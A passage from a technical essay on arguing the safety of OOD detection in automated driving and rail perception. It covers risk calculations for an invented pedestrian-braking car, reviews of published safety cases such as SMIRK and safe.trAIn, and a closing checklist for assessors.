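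Suppose one encounter in 100,000 is OOD, half of those produce a hazardous error, and *e*<sub>in</sub> is one in ten million. The target is at most one failure in a million encounters.

| Case | *p*<sub>ood</sub> | *e*<sub>in</sub> | *d* | Risk | Meets the target of 10<sup>−6</sup>? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's figures | 10<sup>−5</sup> | 10<sup>−7</sup> | 0.95 | 3.5 × 10<sup>−7</sup> | Yes |
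| Weaker OOD detector | 10<sup>−5</sup> | 10<sup>−7</sup> | 0.50 | 2.6 × 10<sup>−6</sup> | No |
| OOD inputs ten times as common | 10<sup>−4</sup> | 10<sup>−7</sup> | 0.95 | 2.6 × 10<sup>−6</sup> | No |
| Familiar errors ten times as common | 10<sup>−5</sup> | 10<sup>−6</sup> | 0.95 | 1.3 × 10<sup>−6</sup> | No |

With the manufacturer's other figures, *d* must be at least 0.82. If the fallback works after 85% of correct alarms, an OOD detector with *d* = 0.95 prevents 81% of the failures on OOD inputs, so the car narrowly misses the target.

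The figures also have to use the same definition of OOD. If the manufacturer widens its definition so that ten times as many people count as OOD, the added people will be less unusual than the original group, and *e*<sub>ood</sub> will probably fall. Combining the old *e*<sub>ood</sub> with the new *p*<sub>ood</sub> would then overstate the risk, while combining the new *e*<sub>ood</sub> with the old *p*<sub>ood</sub> would understate it.

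The formula contains rates but no causes, so its figures may not apply in another city. If the manufacturer measured *e*<sub>ood</sub> at the parade with the barriers, the rate may be much lower where costumed people walk in the open, and barriers around ordinary roadworks may raise *e*<sub>in</sub>. An OOD detector that responds to costumes would not flag the roadworks.

Burton provides the terms for fitting this calculation into a safety case. The acceptance criterion is the lowest tolerable probability that the system does what the safety case guarantees, given that its assumptions hold. For the invented car, this is 0.999999 per encounter. Diagnostic coverage is the share of hazardous errors that a runtime measure catches, and Burton requires a separate target for each class of error. The 0.82 is the target for missed pedestrians who are OOD.

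Burton's analysis of a pedestrian detector lists OOD detection as a measure against false alarms rather than missed pedestrians. The published table is only an excerpt, so it doesn't rule out using OOD detection for missed pedestrians too. But Burton also notes that some classes of error, such as missed objects, may have no effective runtime measure, in which case developers have to prevent more of them before release.

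### Whether an OOD detector should get a number

The calculation treats *d* as something the manufacturer can measure. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) doubt this in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*. Their example is a component that recognises stop signs on public streets in Germany. It is allowed to miss a sign without warning in at most 0.2% of cases, and they want 99.99% confidence that it stays within that limit. With testing alone, the component passes if it misses fewer than 149 of 100,000 signs. They then add other considerations one at a time and calculate how high a failure rate the tests may support.

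| Added to the argument | Highest permitted failure rate in testing |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.20% |
| 0.05% of uses fall outside the intended scope, and all of those fail | 0.15% |
| A runtime monitor catches at least 30% of failures inside the scope | 0.21% |
| A GPS check catches 49.5% of uses outside the scope | 0.25% |
| 0.1% of the test labels are wrong | 0.15% |

The developers can estimate the runtime monitor's detection rate by testing it on a representative sample of failures from German streets. In the example, it detects 85 of about 200 failures, and 30% is the cautious lower limit for the rate. They can also estimate a rate for the GPS check, because half of the out-of-scope uses are driving abroad and the check detects 99% of those.

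Kläs and colleagues don't quantify the effectiveness of advanced detectors that judge whether an image resembles the test data. Developers have no representative sample of inputs from outside the scope, so they can't measure what share of those inputs a detector catches. They do have a representative sample from inside the scope, so they can measure how often it raises false alarms, and they can compare it with other detectors. Kläs and colleagues recommend using these detectors as a last line of defence, but call it "questionable" to rely on them in a quantitative argument.

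This position is very demanding for the invented car. If every OOD encounter counts as a failure and the detector gets no credit, the car meets its target only when OOD encounters are rarer than about one in 1.1 million.

A compromise is to use a measured *d* for kinds of OOD input that the team has listed and tested, and zero for all others. Suppose the listed kinds make up 88% of OOD encounters, as in the earlier Good–Turing estimate, and *d* is 0.95 for those. If half of the unlisted encounters produce a hazardous error, the total risk is 9.2 × 10<sup>−7</sup>, just inside the target. If all of them do, it is 1.5 × 10<sup>−6</sup>, which misses the target. Whether the system meets the target therefore depends on an error rate for inputs that nobody has seen, which is the difficulty Kläs and colleagues describe. They seem right about the unlisted kinds, but too cautious about conditions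 such as scratched lenses, which a team can define, count and reproduce.

### SMIRK, a published safety case for pedestrian braking

Manufacturers rarely publish their safety cases, so outsiders seldom see a complete one. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) built a safety case for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs in an industrial driving simulator. SMIRK uses YOLO, a widely used object detector that processes each image once. The researchers followed AMLAS, which calls for 34 pieces of documentation and evidence, and released both the software and the safety case for others to inspect and reuse.

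The safety argument starts with a deliberately simple design and a minimal ODD. SMIRK uses OOD detection at run time so that it can fail safely on unfamiliar inputs. The researchers tested the model on stored images. They also ran the complete system in the simulator, where a detection leads to braking, because many safety violations don't show up in tests of the model alone.

Borg and colleagues claim to have sufficient evidence for the machine-learning component in this setting. The claim is reasonable for a small, simulated world where the developers control everything that can appear, but it doesn't provide a value of *d* for real streets. The researchers warn that synthetic training data particularly limits the validity of the negative examples, the images without a pedestrian. The same limit applies to the strange objects one might use to test an OOD detector.

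SMIRK's models also don't provide explanations for their outputs, so an assessor has to investigate separately why the system rejected an image. The safety case was large even with the minimal ODD, and a manufacturer that wants to cover town streets in the rain can expect a far larger one. SMIRK is most useful as a worked example of what such an argument has to contain. Anyone can now try to extend its ODD and see which evidence is no longer valid.

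### How confident to be in the argument itself

Even if the calculated risk is acceptable, the argument behind it may be incomplete or invalid. Burton and Herd use the term "assurance uncertainty" for the lack of knowledge about whether it is. They adopt an earlier method that separates the safety argument from the reasons for trusting it, and examine assertions about the context, the evidence and the inference. Their doubts described earlier, about whether OOD inputs matter and what causes the errors, concern the context and the inference. For the evidence, they also ask whether the tests measured the OOD detector under justifiable conditions.

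They grade the uncertainty on a four-level scale. Suppose an OOD detector catches all 299 of 299 examples.

| Level | Source of uncertainty | What it means for the 299 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chance variation | Another 299 might include a miss |
| 2 | Limited statistical confidence | The miss rate could be as high as 1% |
| 3 | Incomplete or unsuitable evidence | The examples may not resemble those on the road |
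| 4 | Lack of knowledge about how the system and its surroundings work | Nobody may have thought of the kinds that matter most |

More examples of the same kind reduce the uncertainty at level 2 but not at levels 3 and 4. Burton and Herd find that the evidence for OOD detection is weakest at these two levels. They recommend dedicated tests, including tests with synthetic data, and targeted experiments to establish whether OOD inputs lead to errors and how often they occur. Paired tests are one type of targeted experiment.

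An assessor can also put a number on the doubt. Suppose the assessor thinks there is a 20% chance that the OOD detector is useless on real OOD inputs. Without it, the risk is 5.1 × 10<sup>−6</sup>. The expected risk is then

$$0.8 \times 3.5 \times 10^{-7} + 0.2 \times 5.1 \times 10^{-6} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{-6}$$

and the car no longer meets its target. To accept the argument, the assessor has to be at least 86% sure that the detector performs as claimed. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification* shows a more elaborate version of this idea: *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) computes confidence values over a safety case for an object detector and links them to evidence from operation. Burton and Herd caution that all such methods start from confidence values that are themselves uncertain and partly subjective. The calculation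 is still useful for showing how little doubt the argument can tolerate.

Bloomfield and Rushby show how much prior confidence in a system can extend the period for which we can expect it to run without failure. If we know only that a system has run for *n* hours without a failure, the chance that it will run for another *n* is about 50%. If we were already 95% sure that it contains no faults, another 10*n* hours without a failure are likely. For conventional software, that prior confidence comes from a thorough understanding of the design. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such an understanding infeasible for machine learning, so *n* hours without a failure can't justify the same tenfold prediction for a neural network.

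Their solution is to trust the network less and surround it with guards, components that check its behaviour and intervene when necessary. A guard that uses no machine learning, such as one that keeps a drone inside a permitted area, can support a strong safety claim. An OOD detector that applies a neural network to the camera image can support only the modest claim that it keeps emergency interventions rare, as long as a conventional backup provides the safety. A poor detector would then make the ride unpleasant, because the backup would intervene often, but not dangerous.

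For pedestrians, though, the conventional backup may not be good enough. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which existing emergency-braking systems helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at intersections. A manufacturer using this argument would first have to show that its backup recognises people in the situations where the network fails.

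### Causal understanding and monitoring in safe.trAIn

The German rail project safe.trAIn gives OOD detection a smaller role. *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (2023) describes the project's aim as a safety argument for AI-based obstacle detection on a driverless regional train. Thomas and Conrad (2025) write in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* that the argument rests on five pillars: development processes suited to perception, unconventional forms of redundancy, a sufficient understanding of what causes the system's behaviour, tests with real and simulated data, and monitoring in operation, which includes OOD detection as one method.

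Causal understanding and monitoring complement each other. Suppose a train's software fails to detect rails covered by fallen leaves. If paired tests show that the leaves cause the errors, the developers can write a requirement for leaf-covered track, collect images of it and test the updated software. The monitor then no longer has to catch that condition, and its alarms can alert developers to conditions nobody has identified yet.

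*Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) applies a similar procedure to the project's track detector, which marks every pixel as track or not track. For each concern about the AI, the developers set goals, derive verifiable requirements, and collect evidence that the detector meets them. Thomas and Conrad would go further and divide the ODD into many small parts, called micro-ODDs, each with its own requirements, example images and tests. They expect a single machine-learning component to reach only a low level of safety integrity this way, perhaps slightly more, so the rest has to come from the design of the whole system.

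The safety target also determines how much the monitor has to contribute. Thomas and Conrad report that safe.trAIn considers a 1% probability of failure on demand appropriate. About 300 independent demands without a failure would support that target, whereas the invented car's target needs about three million encounters. Other analyses of automated trains give stricter targets for some functions. A study of train drivers supports the lenient targets, because it found that drivers could avoid only 30% of collisions with obstacles even in good visibility. Experts still disagree about whether a human driver is the right standard, and passengers may expect more from a machine.

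### Ways to rely less on detection

A manufacturer can make *d* matter less by changing the other terms in the formula, or by limiting the harm while it learns their true values.

| Approach | What it changes | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower ODD | Fewer OOD encounters | A reliable check that the car is inside the ODD |
| Independent sensors | Fewer hazardous errors on all inputs | Sensors that rarely miss the same people |
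| Staged deployment | Fewer people exposed at first | Someone noticing the failures |
| Investigating field errors | Fewer errors over time | Correct diagnoses |

If a narrower ODD reduced OOD encounters to below about one in 560,000, the car would meet its target without an OOD detector. But a rule against driving near costumed people would be useless, because the car would have to recognise them first. Hodge and colleagues note that a system loses its safety guarantees once it leaves the ODD, and that noticing this in a complex environment may itself require OOD detection. The restriction should therefore depend on conditions that are easy to check. For example, the manufacturer could block streets on the map during a carnival, or switch the function off when the temperature makes snow likely.

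Simplifying the task can also help. Burton and Herd suggest requiring the system to detect all obstacles, human or not. A pedestrian's bear costume then matters much less, because the software no longer has to classify the wearer as a pedestrian. The drawback is that the car will also brake more often for harmless objects such as cardboard boxes.

An independent sensor reduces errors whether or not the input is OOD. If the manufacturer adds a thermal camera that finds 90% of the people whom the existing system misses, the risk without an OOD detector falls from 5.1 × 10<sup>−6</sup> to 5.1 × 10<sup>−7</sup>, which meets the target. If the thermal camera finds only half of them, the risk is about 2.6 × 10<sup>−6</sup>. A thick costume that confuses the ordinary camera may also hold in body heat, so the manufacturer can't assume that the two cameras will fail independently. Bloomfield and Rushby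 consider it infeasible to show full independence by testing, because some situations are hard for every system.

The car also has to use the sensors' results correctly when deciding whether to brake. In 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road. Bloomfield and Rushby recount that the radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification between vehicle, bicycle and other object, and the tracker never correctly predicted her path. An assessor should therefore test the combined system as well as each sensor.

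Staged deployment starts with few cars and adds more as evidence accumulates. If 100 cars each pass 300 pedestrians a day, they have about 11 million encounters in a year. We would expect about 4 failures at the manufacturer's calculated risk of 3.5 × 10<sup>−7</sup>, and about 28 if *d* is really 0.5. A year with a small fleet can reveal a badly wrong estimate, but only if someone finds the failures. Most of them involve people on the pavement and cause no accident. A safety driver won't notice them all, so the team would have to review recordings or compare them with a better sensor's data.

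Bloomfield and Rushby accept staged deployment as a way to build up strong claims when there is already good reason for confidence in the system. Without that prior confidence in a neural network, a good first year is much weaker evidence that the second will also be good. Early users and the pedestrians around them also face a greater risk of failure per journey than later ones. The manufacturer should decide in advance how many failures would stop the expansion.

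Investigating errors in the field takes the longest to produce benefits, but it improves both the safety argument and the car. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet considerably safer over time, even if some repairs are imperfect. They also recommend monitoring lesser claims that can give early warning, such as the claim that cars stay at least one metre from pedestrians. If many cars come closer than that, something in the system or its safety case is probably wrong.

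Researchers disagree about how such a warning should affect the safety case. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) describes two approaches: treating each violation as refuting the claim it contradicts, or using counts from operation to gradually revise a probability. *CUBICS* (2026) notes that runtime monitors typically report only whether the system has violated a constraint, not how likely a failure is. The monitoring data may also leave it unclear whether an event happened in rain or at night, making it harder to update the right estimate. Gradual revision suits a rate such as *p*<sub>ood</sub>, but a single clear counterexample should be enough to withdraw a claim such as "the radar always detects a person in the road".

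For the invented car, an independent sensor and a few easily checked restrictions seem a better choice than a more sophisticated OOD detector. They reduce errors that an OOD detector would not catch, and engineers can test them with ordinary people as well as unusual ones. The manufacturer can still fit the OOD detector and use its alarms to find new conditions.

### A checklist for assessors

1. Apply the written definition of OOD to a sample of recorded hazardous errors. If most of them are familiar inputs, reject the first premise.
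2. Recalculate the risk with *d* = 0. If the system still meets its target, the OOD detector is a bonus. If not, find the lowest *d* that would be enough and compare it with the lower confidence limit from the tests.
3. Ask for *d* by condition, and check that the developers kept each tested condition out of the detector's tuning.
4. Wherever the safety case blames an error on an unfamiliar property, ask for a paired test that removes only that property.
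5. Time the fallback from the first image of the person to the moment the car is slow enough, on the worst road surface in the ODD.
6. Look for places where someone has multiplied two failure rates, and ask for the evidence that the failures are independent.
7. Ask which finding from the road would make the manufacturer withdraw the claim, and who has the authority to do it.
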